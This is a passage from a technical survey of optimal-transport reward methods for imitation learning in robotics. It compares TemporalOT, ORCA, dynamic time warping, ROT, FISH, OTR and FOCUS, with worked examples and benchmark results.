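TemporalOT averaged 61.1 per cent, against 35.5 for the better of the two plain baselines. Some of that gap comes from the discount factor, because the plain reward did better with 0.9 on some tasks and with 0.99 on others. Choosing the better value for each task in hindsight raises the plain average to 44.0, still 17 points below TemporalOT. TemporalOT was also more consistent between seeds. On Stick-push, its standard deviation was 2.6 points, compared with 41.5 for plain transport.

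Removing either the window cost or the band reduced performance in the ablations. The band mattered more for opening the door, and the window cost for pushing with the stick. Intermediate values of $k_c$ and $k_m$ worked best, since long windows blur the current moment and a very narrow band compares each frame with too few others. Fu and colleagues also tried centring the band on the lowest-cost match among the expert's first $i$ frames instead of on frame $i$, which improved the results slightly.

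The sparse task reward did much better than TemporalOT on Door-lock and Window-open. On most of the other tasks, the agent trained with the sparse reward never succeeded by chance, so it had no reward to learn from. Once an agent does succeed, the sparse reward marks success exactly, while a transport reward can only approximate it.

TemporalOT can also fail for reasons unrelated to time order. In the Hand-insert task, a typical unsuccessful agent copied the arm's path into the hole but left the block behind. The block is nearly the same colour as the table, and Fu and colleagues suspect the encoder missed it.

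Fu and colleagues also tested the assumption about pace by keeping only every second, third or fourth frame of the demonstration. On Basketball, success fell from 94 per cent at the original speed to 92, 77 and 44 per cent. They attribute the drop to important moments missing from the shorter videos, but the mismatch in pace also grew. Dong and colleagues later compared TemporalOT with rewards computed without a transport plan.

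### Learning the beginning first

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation Learning from Observation with Automatic Discount Scheduling*, changed the discount factor and kept the match as it was. They started from the basketball task, in which the arm must grasp a ball and carry it to a basket. The agent soon learned to grasp the ball when given only the first part of the demonstration, but when given the whole demonstration, it swept the ball out of view and moved its empty gripper to the basket.

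The sweep earns a good return because an empty gripper on its way to the basket looks much like the expert's gripper. While exploring, the agent sometimes lifts the ball but then drops it or fails to carry it further, so its later images look less like the demonstration than the sweep's do.

Suppose the sweep earns −0.4 per step for the first 20 steps and −0.2 per step for the next 80, while a clumsy lift earns −0.1 and then −0.4 over the same steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the sweep has a return of −16.3 and the lift −19.9, so the agent prefers the sweep. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the returns are −3.8 and −1.4, so it prefers the lift. A low discount factor therefore helps the agent learn the grasp but gives it little reason to copy the end of the task.

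Automatic discount scheduling starts with a low discount factor and raises it as the agent progresses through the demonstration. After each episode, it takes these steps:

1. For each agent frame, find the most similar expert frame and write down its number.
2. Find the longest strictly increasing subsequence of these numbers, which may skip entries. A perfect copy of a three-frame demonstration gives 1, 2, 3, with length 3. An agent that stalls at the second frame gives 1, 2, 2, with length 2, and a reversed agent gives 3, 2, 1, with length 1.
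3. Let $k$ be the number of steps the agent has mastered so far. Compute this length over the first $k+1$ steps, using whichever demonstration gives the highest value. If the result is at least 90 per cent of the lowest value between any two demonstrations, raise $k$ by one.
4. Set $\gamma = 0.2^{1/k}$.

The last rule sets the discount factor so that a reward $k$ steps ahead has one fifth of the weight of an immediate one, where $k$ is the number of steps the agent has mastered. It is 0.85 when the agent has mastered 10 steps, 0.97 at 50 and 0.98 at 100. On Basketball, the discount factor stopped rising for a while as the agent worked on grasping and lifting the ball.

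In 2023, Liu and colleagues tested the schedule on nine Meta-World tasks with ten demonstrations each and eight seeds. It had the highest final success rate on seven. In further tests it consistently outperformed four fixed discount factors between 0.9 and 0.99, and it generally did better than schedules that raised the factor at a preset rate. Starting with a shortened demonstration and lengthening it over time also improved on plain optimal transport, but by less.

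They also tried using the increasing subsequence as the reward, but this worked poorly. An imitation reward needs to measure distance as well as order, because a reward based only on order gives no further guidance once the agent's frames match the expert's in the right order, even if the gripper still misses the ball.

The schedule did less well when Fu and colleagues tested it with two demonstrations and moving goals. It averaged 35.9 per cent, almost the same as plain transport with a fixed discount factor of 0.9, but it beat TemporalOT on Push, by 17.2 per cent to 8.4. The standard for progress depended on only two videos, which may partly explain the weaker result.

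### Dynamic time warping

Dynamic time warping is an older method for aligning two sequences that run at different speeds, and it became well known through speech recognition. It looks for the cheapest path through the cost matrix. The path starts by pairing the two first states, ends by pairing the two last, never goes back in time and never skips a state. With $D_{0,0} = 0$ and all other entries in row 0 and column 0 infinite, the recursion is

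$$D_{i,j} = C_{ij} + \min\{D_{i-1,j},\; D_{i,j-1},\; D_{i-1,j-1}\}$$

The three options correspond to the agent advancing, the expert advancing or both advancing. The bottom right entry of $D$ is the total cost, which is 4 for the reversed agent and 0 for a perfect copy. An agent that waits at the start and visits 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2 also has a cost of 0, because its first three states can all pair with the expert's first.

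Researchers often use the method to line up demonstrations before learning from them, as in *Collaborative Robot Learning from Demonstrations using Hidden Markov Model State Distribution* (2018). It can also serve as a training signal. *Data-driven simulator of multi-animal behavior with unknown dynamics* (2025) subtracts the warping distance from a task reward for touching, to preserve the order of each movement. *SURE* (2026) uses a version with a soft minimum as a supervised loss for robot actions, and subtracts a self-comparison term much as the Sinkhorn divergence does.

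Time warping has a serious weakness as a reward for trial-and-error learning, because it ignores how long the agent stalls at one of the expert's states. Suppose the agent moves from 0 to 1 and stays there for the rest of the episode. All its states at position 1 can pair with the expert's state at position 1, which adds nothing to the total distance. The last one must also pair with the expert's state at position 2, which adds 1, so the total is 1 whether the stall lasts two steps or two hundred. If the agent instead moves to position 2 on the last step, the total is 0, the same as for an agent that went there directly.

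Time warping lacks the marginal constraints that penalise a long stall in ordinary transport. In addition, the penalty for never finishing comes at the end of the episode, so discounting almost removes its effect on the agent's early decisions. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a penalty 100 steps away has a weight of about 0.00003.

A band can limit stalls here too. *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems* (2025) describes the standard band, which allows a pairing only if $|i - j| \le w$. TemporalOT's band has the same form and relies on the same assumption about pace.

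### Rewarding ordered coverage

Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, replaced the match with a score for how well the agent has covered the demonstration's frames in order. Their method is called ORCA, short for ordered coverage alignment. It first turns each distance into a number between 0 and 1:

$$P_{t,j} = e^{-\lambda\, d(x_t,\, y_j)}$$

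They interpret this as the probability that the agent is at the expert's frame $j$ at time $t$. The coverage $C_{t,j}$, which is not a cost here, measures how well the agent has visited frames 1 to $j$ in order by time $t$:

$$C_{t,j} = \max\bigl(P_{t,j}\,C_{t,j-1},\; C_{t-1,j}\bigr)$$

The first term multiplies the coverage of the earlier frames by how close the agent is to frame $j$ now, so a late frame counts for little until the agent has covered the frames before it. The second keeps any coverage the agent has already achieved. To start the recursion, the coverage is 0 before the first time step, and the first frame, which has no earlier frames to cover, uses a factor of 1 in their place. The reward is

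$$r_t = C_{t,\,T_E - 1}\,P_{t,\,T_E}$$

The reward uses the coverage of every frame except the last, multiplied by the agent's current closeness to the last frame. If it used $C_{t,T_E}$ instead, an agent could reach the goal once, leave, and keep its reward.

Take the expert at 0, 1 and 2, an agent that stalls at 0, 1 and 1, and $\lambda = 1$. The coverage table, with time steps as rows, is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.37 & 0.05 \\ 1 & 1 & 0.37 \\ 1 & 1 & 0.37 \end{pmatrix}$$

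The rewards are 0.05, 0.37 and 0.37. A perfect copy earns 0.05, 0.37 and 1, and the reversed agent earns 0.05, 0.14 and 0.05. Unlike a transport reward, each of these rewards depends only on the states up to that moment, so later steps cannot change it. Because it still depends on earlier states, Huey and colleagues gave the policy the share of the episode that had elapsed as an extra input.

They also built small grid worlds in which plain transport, time warping and TemporalOT each fail to penalise a bad trajectory. Similar failures occur on a line when the demonstration contains a long pause, such as positions 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. The table compares five agents on this demonstration. Lower is better for the three costs, and higher is better for ORCA. Transport is unregularised, the band uses $k_m = 1$ with single-frame costs, and the warping cost is a sum along the path.

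| Agent's positions | Plain transport cost | Banded transport cost | Warping cost | ORCA total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 (exact copy) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.57 |
| 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 (finishes early) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 4.42 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 (stalls, then finishes) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 2.52 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 (never finishes) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.93 |
| 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 (backwards) | 0 | 1.00 | 6 | 0.21 |

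Both transport costs rank the agent that never finishes above the one that finishes early. The expert spent two thirds of its time at position 0, so the marginal constraints penalise an agent that leaves sooner. The band stops the backwards agent from getting a perfect score, but that agent still ties with the one that finishes early. Time warping gives the three finishers the same score and ranks them above the two agents that don't finish. ORCA also ranks the finishers above the rest. It scores the early finisher above the agent that stalls, but also far above the exact copy, which is a mistake if the expert's pause had a purpose, such as waiting for glue to set.

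### Results with sped-up demonstrations

Huey and colleagues tested these rewards on ten Meta-World tasks, with one video per task. They used each video at its original speed and also in a version where everything after the first fifth was five to ten times faster. They stretched TemporalOT's band, so a constant difference in pace would not have put it at a disadvantage. The table gives average returns as a fraction of the expert's. The subgoal counter is a simple hand-written reward that moves on to the next frame once the agent is similar enough to the current one.

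| Reward | Original speed | Sped up |
|---|---|---|
| Plain transport | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| TemporalOT | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Dynamic time warping | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Subgoal counter | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| ORCA without pretraining | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| ORCA | 0.57 | 0.50 |

With the sped-up videos, ORCA reached 0.50 and TemporalOT reached 0.11, less than the subgoal counter. In one example, TemporalOT trained an arm to open a door so slowly that it ran out of time. Even at the original speed, TemporalOT did no better than plain transport, although it had a large lead in the tests by Fu and colleagues.

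Fu and colleagues counted an episode as successful if the agent had solved the task at the last step. Huey and colleagues instead used a return that counts every step at which the task is solved, so an agent that finishes sooner scores higher and can outscore the expert. ORCA directly rewards finishing early, so some of its lead may reflect speed rather than a higher chance of success.

ORCA's average also hides large differences between tasks. With the sped-up videos, it scored between 0.62 and 1.25 on five tasks and no more than 0.28 on the other five, including 0.01 on Basketball and 0 on Push.

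### Why ORCA needs a head start

The full version of ORCA trains on TemporalOT's reward for the first half of training and on its own reward for the second half. Without this pretraining, the agent can end up covering some frames poorly and the rest well. On a line with the expert at 0, 1 and 2, an agent that skips the middle frame by jumping from 0 to 2 and staying there earns 0.05, 0.37 and 0.37. The agent that stalled at position 1 earned the same rewards without ever reaching the goal.

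The same thing happened in Stick-push, where the arm has to pick up a stick and push a bottle with it. The arm starts close to the stick, so it gets partial credit for the early frames without grasping anything. Without pretraining, the agent went straight to the bottle and pushed it without the stick. Pretraining with TemporalOT encourages the agent to spend about equal time on each frame, so the pretrained agent had at least attempted the grasp before training switched to ORCA's reward. At the original speed, pretraining raised the score on this task from 0 to 0.48.

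Pretraining helps only if the first reward teaches something useful. With the sped-up videos, it changed the average by 0.01. Huey and colleagues also trained a simulated humanoid to raise or lower its arms without falling, using ten frames interpolated between the starting pose and the goal. ORCA averaged 62.7 successful steps out of 120 without pretraining and 43.3 with it, because TemporalOT, the reward used for pretraining, had almost completely failed. In their abstract, they report a 6.6-fold improvement over the best frame-matching method on these tasks, which compares the pretrained score with TemporalOT's 6.55. Plain transport scored 14.7 in the full results, so the improvement over it was about threefold.

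ORCA was more robust to fast demonstrations than to slow ones containing pauses. Huey and colleagues suggest that the agents followed the general motion but missed details, such as lining up the gripper, and that TemporalOT gave them a poor start. The recursion could also contribute, because a pause repeats the same frame and each copy multiplies the coverage by the same factor. Ten copies of a frame that the agent matches at 0.9 multiply the coverage by about 0.35, and an 80-frame demonstration matched at 0.9 throughout gives a final reward of about 0.0002. A frame that the agent can never reach also reduces the coverage of every frame after it.

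### Choosing a remedy by pace

TemporalOT's band is suitable when the agent can move at about the expert's pace, and $k_m$ should then be the largest delay the designer will accept. The band also still requires the agent to spend as long in each state as the expert did, which is useful when durations matter. If the agent is slower or faster by a constant factor, a stretched band should work.

ORCA is the better choice when the pace varies unpredictably and only the order matters. Pretraining on another reward is worthwhile if that reward produces at least partial success. Time warping also tolerates an uneven pace, but it needs a band or a task reward to discourage stalling. Automatic discount scheduling addresses a different problem, the distraction caused by late rewards, so a designer could combine it with any of these methods. However, it measures progress by comparing the first $k$ steps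 of both trajectories, so a much slower agent may appear to make no progress.

An agent may start partway through a movement, and comparing it with a single expert segment from the wrong phase could pull the policy towards a poor target. Cândido Ramos and colleagues therefore match short stretches of behaviour to several expert segments. This finds a suitable place in the demonstration but does not guarantee that the agent performs the whole movement in order.

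Differences in starting position can matter as much as pace. In *TimeRewarder*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025) widened the range of starting positions for the robot and the objects in ten Meta-World tasks. TemporalOT then did no better than plain transport or automatic discount scheduling, and its success rate was close to zero when the trajectories differed. ORCA sometimes beat discount scheduling, but its results varied greatly between tasks. The researchers were proposing a rival reward, which predicts how far apart in time two frames are. However, discount scheduling, which also performed poorly in their comparisons, was an earlier method by the same lead author.

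## Training an agent on the transport reward

The learning algorithm can matter as much as the reward. Chang and colleagues trained two standard algorithms on the same transport reward from one demonstration. On the simulated humanoid, TD3 reached 74 per cent of the expert's return, while DDPG, the older algorithm that TD3 refines, reached 16 per cent. On four simpler tasks, the two were within eight percentage points of each other.

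### The online loop

Most of these agents have an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which here predicts returns. Haldar, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *Watch and Match*, train both with a version of DDPG:

1. The agent acts for one episode, adding a little random noise to each action so that it tries new movements.
2. When the episode ends, the program encodes its images, builds the cost matrix and runs the Sinkhorn algorithm.
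3. It computes the transport reward for every step and multiplies it by 10.
4. It adds the images, actions and rewards to a replay buffer, which holds up to 150,000 steps of past experience.
5. The critic trains on a random batch of 256 steps from the buffer.
6. The actor shifts its actions in the direction that raises the critic's prediction.

The last two steps run after every second action, so the networks keep training during an episode, but only on episodes that already have rewards. The critic's target for a stored step combines three observed rewards with a prediction:

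$$y = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \gamma^3 \min_{k=1,2} Q_k(s_{t+3}, a_{t+3})$$

Here $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are slowly updated copies of two separately trained critics. The target uses the lower of their two predictions because a single critic tends to overestimate, and the actor then exploits the critic's errors.

A replay buffer lets the agent use each interaction in many updates. Sinkhorn Imitation Learning, Papagiannis and Li's method, discards its data after each round. In tests by Chang and colleagues, a version that compares transitions reached at most 25 per cent of the expert's return on any of five tasks after a million interactions, whether it had one, four or ten demonstrations. Chang and colleagues' own method, which reuses data, did far better, but it also uses a different cost function.

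### Old rewards in the buffer

A stored reward records how well an old episode matched the demonstration. Chang and colleagues justify training on it with the upper bound mentioned earlier. Let $\tau_n$ be a trajectory from the current policy, $\tau_{n-m}$ one from an earlier policy, and $\tau_E$ the demonstration. The rewards of the old episode add up to minus its own transport cost. If the current policy does at least as well as the earlier one, then

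$$W(\tau_n, \tau_E) \;\le\; W(\tau_{n-m}, \tau_E) \;=\; -\sum_i r_i^{(n-m)}$$

For example, if the old episode's distance from the expert was 0.5 and the current policy's is 0.3, the stored rewards overstate how far the agent now is from the expert.

The bound follows almost immediately from its assumption, and agents often get worse for a while during training. The bound also applies to episode totals, whereas the critic learns from single steps drawn from many episodes. It therefore makes reuse reasonable but does not show that the critic's predictions are accurate.

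The bound also needs a fixed cost function, which Chang and colleagues have because they compare raw states. If the costs depend on an encoder that keeps training, the bound can fail. Suppose the program stored an old episode with a cost of 0.3. The agent has since improved, and its latest episode would have cost 0.2 under the same encoder. But the encoder has changed in a way that doubles all distances, so the program stores 0.4. The worse episode now has the lower stored cost, and the critic learns from both.

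Recomputing every stored reward would solve this, but the program would have to encode all the stored images again. Haldar and colleagues instead compute rewards with a separate copy of the encoder, which they refresh only every 20,000 steps. Rewards computed between two refreshes are consistent with each other, but a full buffer still mixes rewards from several versions of the copy.

The simplest solution is to freeze the encoder, as FISH does. *Teach a Robot to FISH* tested this on two real tasks. A robot hand picked up a dollar bill in 8 of 10 trials with a frozen encoder, and in none with an encoder that kept training. The robot flipped a bagel in 9 of 10 trials with either encoder.

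### Starting from a cloned policy

An agent that starts with random movements may need hundreds of thousands of steps, which is too many for most real robots. If the demonstration includes actions, behaviour cloning can provide a better starting point. But the critic still starts from random weights, so its first predictions are close to meaningless, and an actor that follows them soon loses what it learned from cloning. In ablations by Haldar and colleagues, cloning the policy first and then training on the transport reward worked little better than starting from scratch.

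Their method, Regularized Optimal Transport (ROT), also keeps the policy close to the demonstrated actions while the critic favours the cloned policy. The actor $\pi$ maximises

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\bigl[Q(s,\pi(s))\bigr] \;-\; \alpha\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s^E,a^E)}\bigl[\|a^E - \pi(s^E)\|^2\bigr]$$

The first term is the critic's prediction, averaged over states from the buffer. The second is the behaviour cloning error, averaged over the demonstration's states $s^E$ and actions $a^E$. The constant $\alpha$ is 0.03 in all the experiments. The weight $\lambda$ is the share of states in a batch where the critic gives a higher value to the cloned policy's action than to the current policy's.

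Suppose the critic rates the cloned action higher than the current policy's action in 192 of 256 states. Then $\lambda = 0.75$, the critic's prediction has a weight of 0.25 and the cloning error has a weight of 0.0225. If the policy improves until the cloned action is rated higher in only 64 states, the weights become 0.75 and 0.0075. The relative weight of cloning falls to a ninth of its earlier value without a preset schedule. In the experiments, this rule did as well as a carefully tuned schedule and sometimes better. However, the rule depends on the critic, which is least reliable at the start, when protecting the policy matters most.

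Haldar and colleagues tested ROT on 20 simulated tasks with camera images. They used ten demonstrations for each of ten control tasks, 50 for each of three robotics tasks, and one for each of seven Meta-World tasks. On average, ROT reached 90 per cent of expert performance 7.8 times faster than the best competing method for each task. Two tasks, with speed-ups of 35 and 50, account for much of that average, and the median is about 3.7. ROT was slower on one task, pushing an object to a target. On two others, neither method reached 90 per cent in a million steps.

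The competing methods, an adversarial method and plain Sinkhorn matching, started from random policies, so part of ROT's speed-up comes from using the expert's actions. In a fairer test of the reward, the adversarial method had the same cloned start and the same weighting as ROT. It improved, but ROT was still more stable and usually faster. ROT also learned faster than reinforcement learning with the true task reward. With the demonstrations and the same weighting added, reinforcement learning did slightly better than ROT, as one would expect if the transport reward is a good but imperfect substitute for the true one.

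The real-robot trials used an arm with a fixed camera and covered 14 tasks, such as hanging a mug, stacking cups and pouring almonds. Each task had one demonstration and an hour of practice, about 6,000 steps. Over 20 starting positions per task, ROT succeeded in 90.1 per cent of trials and the cloned policy in 36.1 per cent. The adversarial version started from the cloned policy but got worse with practice, succeeding in 14.6 per cent.

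The goal stayed in the same place throughout these trials, so the robot had to reach a familiar movement from new starting positions but never had to adapt that movement to a new object position. ROT did much worse on two tasks where the camera images barely showed whether the robot had succeeded: pressing a switch and putting a peg into the smallest box. An image of the peg behind the box looks almost the same as one of the peg inside it, so the two earn nearly the same reward, and more practice would not correct this.

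### A correction on top of a fixed policy

FISH avoids the forgetting problem by never changing the starting policy. It trains a second network, the residual policy, whose output it adds to the action of a fixed base policy:

$$a = a^{\text{base}} + a^{\text{res}}$$

The residual policy takes the encoded image and the base action as input and learns from the transport reward in the usual loop. The base policy does not have to be a neural network. For the robot hand and a mobile robot, it replays the demonstrated actions. For the robot arm, it finds the most similar demonstration images and averages their actions, weighting closer matches more.

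In 2023, *Teach a Robot to FISH* tested this on nine tasks with real robots, using one to three demonstrations lasting less than a minute in total and at most 20 minutes of practice. For the arm and the hand, the object's position changed in each episode, unlike in the ROT trials. The mobile robot's own starting position varied. The table gives success rates in per cent, from five trials per task on the mobile robot and ten on the others.

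| Robot and task | Base policy alone | ROT | FISH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile robot: open a door | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Mobile robot: open a drawer | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Mobile robot: switch off a light | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| Hand: flip a cube | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Hand: spin a bottle cap | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Hand: pick up a dollar bill | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Arm: put a peg in a cup | 30 | 50 | 90 |
| Arm: flip a bagel | 30 | 50 | 90 |
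| Arm: insert a key | 30 | 60 | 80 |

FISH has an average success rate of 93 per cent and ROT 24 per cent. Both use a transport reward, so the gap comes mainly from how the agent learns from that reward. ROT starts from a neural network cloned from a minute of data, and that network almost never succeeded on the hand or the mobile robot. ROT also had only a third of the practice time it had in its own trials.

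Another advantage of FISH was that the designer could choose which parts of the action the residual policy could change. For the bagel, it corrected only the arm's vertical position. For the hand, it corrected only some of the 16 joints, while ROT explored all of them and drove the fingers into each other. Restricting the corrections is sensible engineering, but it reintroduces human knowledge of the task. On the bagel task, FISH learned more slowly when it could correct every part of the action, though it still beat the other methods.

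The base policy also needs to suit the task. When the base policy replayed the demonstration, FISH succeeded 8 times out of 10 on the dollar bill but only once on the bagel. With the nearest-image policy, it succeeded 0 times on the dollar bill and 9 on the bagel. A fully random start failed on both. Adding ROT's adaptive weight, here to keep the corrections small, reduced successes to 4 on both tasks, from 9 on the bagel and 8 on the dollar bill. FISH already protects the base policy from being forgotten, so the added weight only prevents the corrections from becoming large enough to help.

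Small corrections can't adapt a movement to every object. After practice with new objects, the arm could flip several kinds of bread but not a soft flatbread, which needs a different movement. The hand picked up other bills and cards but not a thick wallet. HuDOR, the object-tracking method from 2024, also replays a movement and learns corrections to it. For large pretrained policies, an alternative to trial and error with a reward at every step is to rank whole attempts by transport cost, as in the cup, fork and chips experiments.

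### Labelling a fixed dataset

Some agents cannot practise at all, but a large set of recordings may already exist. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from such a dataset without further interaction, and it normally requires a reward for every step. *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning* supplies those rewards with a method called Optimal Transport Reward labelling (OTR). The recordings must contain actions, but the demonstration needs only states:

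1. For each recorded episode, compute the cosine costs between its states and the demonstration's, and find the plan with the Sinkhorn algorithm.
2. Give each step its transport reward and squash it with an exponential.
3. Train any offline learning algorithm on the labelled dataset.

The program pads shorter episodes to 1,000 steps so that a graphics card can process many episodes at once. The added states have zero weight, so they do not affect the matching. Labelling added about two minutes to a 20-minute training run, whereas methods that train a network to supply the reward added at least ten minutes.

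The main tests used implicit Q-learning, which learns values only from actions in the dataset and so doesn't rely on predictions about untried actions. The data came from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. For each of three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d), "medium" data come from a half-trained policy, "replay" data from everything recorded while training an agent to that level, and "medium-expert" data from a mix of half-trained and expert policies. The table gives the total score across the three robots, with one demonstration and ten random seeds for OTR.

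| Method | Medium | Replay | Medium-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 192 | 213 | 288 |
| OTR | 201 | 192 | 292 |
| Reward network (ORIL) | 158 | 203 | 228 |
| Lowest reward for all unlabelled data (UDS) | 166 | 105 | 224 |
| DemoDICE | 171 | 129 | 285 |
| Behaviour cloning on all data | 171 | 81 | 215 |

ORIL trains a network to distinguish the demonstration from the unlabelled data, and DemoDICE is an offline imitation method that reweights the recorded data. OTR is the most consistent of the methods that don't use true rewards, although ORIL beats it on the replay data, where episode quality varies most. OTR also matched training with the true rewards on six maze datasets, with a total score of 384 against 378, and on the robot-hand datasets.

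The choice of demonstration favoured the learner. The experimenters used the hidden reward to pick the episode with the highest true return from the learner's own dataset, so the learner already had that episode and its actions. In the medium datasets, the "expert" was only the best attempt of a half-trained policy. A demonstration from a different source could be harder to match.

The choice of offline algorithm also affects the result. With TD3-BC, which adds a cloning term to TD3, the total over the nine locomotion datasets was 657 with OTR's labels and 692 with the true rewards. Two datasets account for the entire gap. The greedy reward of Dadashi and colleagues was even more sensitive to its inputs. With ten demonstrations and implicit Q-learning, it scored 638 when it compared states and actions, but only 6 when it compared states alone. OTR scored 694 from states alone. The two methods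 use different cost functions as well as different solvers, so these scores don't isolate the effect of greedy versus optimal matching.

### Several demonstrations

An episode can be scored against more than one demonstration in several ways. OTR matches the episode with each demonstration separately and keeps the rewards from the demonstration that gives the highest total. Another common method pools the states from all the demonstrations and uses a sample of them as a single demonstration. *On Combining Expert Demonstrations in Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport* (Sebag, Cohen and Deisenroth, 2023) proposes averaging the demonstrations instead.

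The average of the demonstrations is a barycentre, the distribution with the smallest average squared Wasserstein distance to all of them. To reduce computation, the method projects every state onto 50 random directions. On a line, the best match between two equally long lists of points pairs them in sorted order, so sorting replaces the Sinkhorn algorithm. If one expert visits 0, 1 and 2 and another visits 0, 2 and 4, the barycentre is 0, 1.5 and 3. Pooling the demonstrations instead gives 0, 0, 1, 2, 2 and 4, and a random sample of three could be 0, 0 and 1, which leaves out the end of both demonstrations.

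The three rules behave very differently when the experts solve a task in different ways. Suppose one expert passes an obstacle a metre to its left and the other a metre to its right. The table gives the squared-distance transport cost of an agent's sideways position.

| Agent's path | Keep the best | Pool the states | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right of the obstacle | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Straight into the obstacle | 1 | 1 | 0 |

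Keeping the best demonstration is the only rule that rewards the agent for choosing a side. Pooling the demonstrations requires half the agent's weight to match the left-hand route, so an agent that copies the right-hand expert perfectly scores worse than one that hits the obstacle. Averaging the demonstrations gives a perfect score to an agent that hits the obstacle.

Averaging makes more sense when the experts do the same thing with small variations. Sebag and colleagues tested it on two simple balancing tasks, a pendulum and a pole on a cart. For each task, they ran one experiment with five experts whose pendulums or poles differed in length from the agent's, and another with five whose pendulums or carts differed in mass. In all four experiments, the agent earned more reward with averaging than with pooling throughout training, and its results varied less between runs. In the pendulum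 experiment on length, the experts' lengths averaged 1.04 and the agent's was 1, so an average of their behaviour was likely to suit the agent. Sebag and colleagues did not test the rule of keeping the best demonstration.

That rule is the safest default if the demonstrations may contain different strategies. But it selects one demonstration for the whole episode, so it cannot reward an agent for combining the first half of one demonstration with the second half of another. Matching shorter pieces would allow this.

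### Differentiating through the simulator

All the methods so far treat the environment as a black box, so the agent has to infer which actions to prefer from the rewards of many trials. A differentiable simulator also computes how the next state would change if the action changed slightly. Suppose a hand at position 0 moves by $a$, the expert's hand is at 1, and the cost is the squared distance $(1-a)^2$. At $a = 0.2$ the derivative is $-1.6$, so the policy should increase $a$. The agent learns this direction from a single trial, whereas a black-box learner would need to compare several.

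FOCUS, the method of Cândido Ramos and colleagues, applies this to a transport reward. It differentiates the costs, the Sinkhorn iterations and the simulated physics, and passes the result back to the policy's weights. Over a long episode with many foot contacts, such gradients become unstable, so FOCUS works with short windows:

1. Run the policy for 32 steps in each of 64 parallel simulations.
2. Draw eight random segments of 32 steps from the demonstrations, and compute a transport plan between each agent window and each segment.
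3. Give segment $k$, with transport cost $\ell_k$, the weight $w_k = e^{-\ell_k/\beta} / \sum_j e^{-\ell_j/\beta}$, where $\beta = 0.5$.
4. Average the costs of each step over the eight segments with these weights, and turn the result into a reward.
5. Change the policy to raise the discounted rewards in the window plus a critic's prediction for everything after it:

$$J = \sum_{t=0}^{31} \gamma^t r_t + \gamma^{32}\, V(s_{32})$$

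The weights in step 3 favour the lowest-cost segment without discarding the others. If two segments have costs of 0.2 and 1.2, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. This weighting matters for walking because a random segment may start with the wrong leg. In a separate test, Cândido Ramos and colleagues started with a segment about half a stride out of phase and added seven random alternatives. The lowest-cost segment was in the right phase in 46 to 72 per cent of cases, depending on the task.

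FOCUS also differentiates through the weights. In the example, the gradient pushes the policy towards the first segment and slightly away from the second, because increasing the second segment's cost lowers its weight and so the weighted average. As a result, the policy settles on one phase instead of between the two.

Differentiation also reduces the credit-assignment error described earlier, because FOCUS accounts for an action's effect on earlier rewards within the same window.

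Cândido Ramos and colleagues tested how much the training method matters by giving the same rewards to two standard black-box algorithms, SAC and PPO. They also replaced the transport plan with a direct step-by-step comparison. The table gives returns as a percentage of the expert's, averaged over six seeds, after 10 million interactions for Hopper and Ant and 15 million for the two humanoids. Every method used eight demonstrations that did not include actions.

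| Training method and cost | Hopper | Ant | Humanoid | Muscle-driven legs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCUS, cosine | 98 | 90 | 93 | 89 |
| FOCUS, squared Euclidean | 99 | 82 | 82 | 91 |
| FOCUS, step-by-step, squared Euclidean | 95 | 46 | 60 | 58 |
| SAC, cosine | 84 | 22 | 24 | 7 |
| SAC, squared Euclidean | 34 | 20 | 22 | 12 |
| PPO, cosine | 59 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| PPO, squared Euclidean | 92 | 11 | 5 | 1 |

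FOCUS did better in every comparison, by a wide margin on the three harder tasks. The methods differ in their whole learning algorithm, so the simulator's gradients may not explain all of the gap. Black-box learning from a transport reward can also work better than it does in these rows. Chang and colleagues' method, which matches whole episodes, nearly equalled FOCUS on Ant with the same number of interactions, but it failed on the humanoid and the muscle-driven legs, where gradients seem to help most.

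Even with the same squared Euclidean cost, matching by transport beat the step-by-step comparison on all four tasks, though only slightly on Hopper. On the muscle-driven legs, matching took less than 1 per cent of the training time.

Without the critic, the cosine version dropped from 93 to 33 per cent on the humanoid and the squared version from 82 to 2, because a 32-step window gives little information about whether the robot is about to fall. FOCUS did not always lead when the methods were compared by computing time instead of interactions. On Ant, a simpler method that differentiates a nearest-neighbour loss reached 100 per cent in three hours, compared with 92 for the better version of FOCUS.

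FOCUS needs a differentiable physics simulator, and Cândido Ramos and colleagues tested it only on simulated walking, running and hopping. These movements repeat, so almost any short window of good behaviour closely matches some part of the demonstration. In a task such as making coffee, which has steps that occur only once, an agent could keep matching one segment well without reaching the next.

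## Is the transport computation needed?

Good results with a transport reward don't show whether the distance between states or the transport plan is responsible. *Is Optimal Transport Necessary for Inverse Reinforcement Learning?* (Dong, Omori and Ross, 2025) kept the distance but replaced the plan with simpler rules, and reported that these did as well as transport or better. The 2026 revision, *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations*, drew a narrower conclusion, that distance alone is often enough for learning from a fixed dataset, but an agent that learns by trial and error also needs some form of time order. The results below come from the revision.

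### Four rules

Two of the four rules solve a transport problem: the standard transport reward, and TemporalOT, with its short windows and its band around the diagonal. The third is the nearest-state reward,

$$r_i = -\min_{j} c(x_i, y_j)$$

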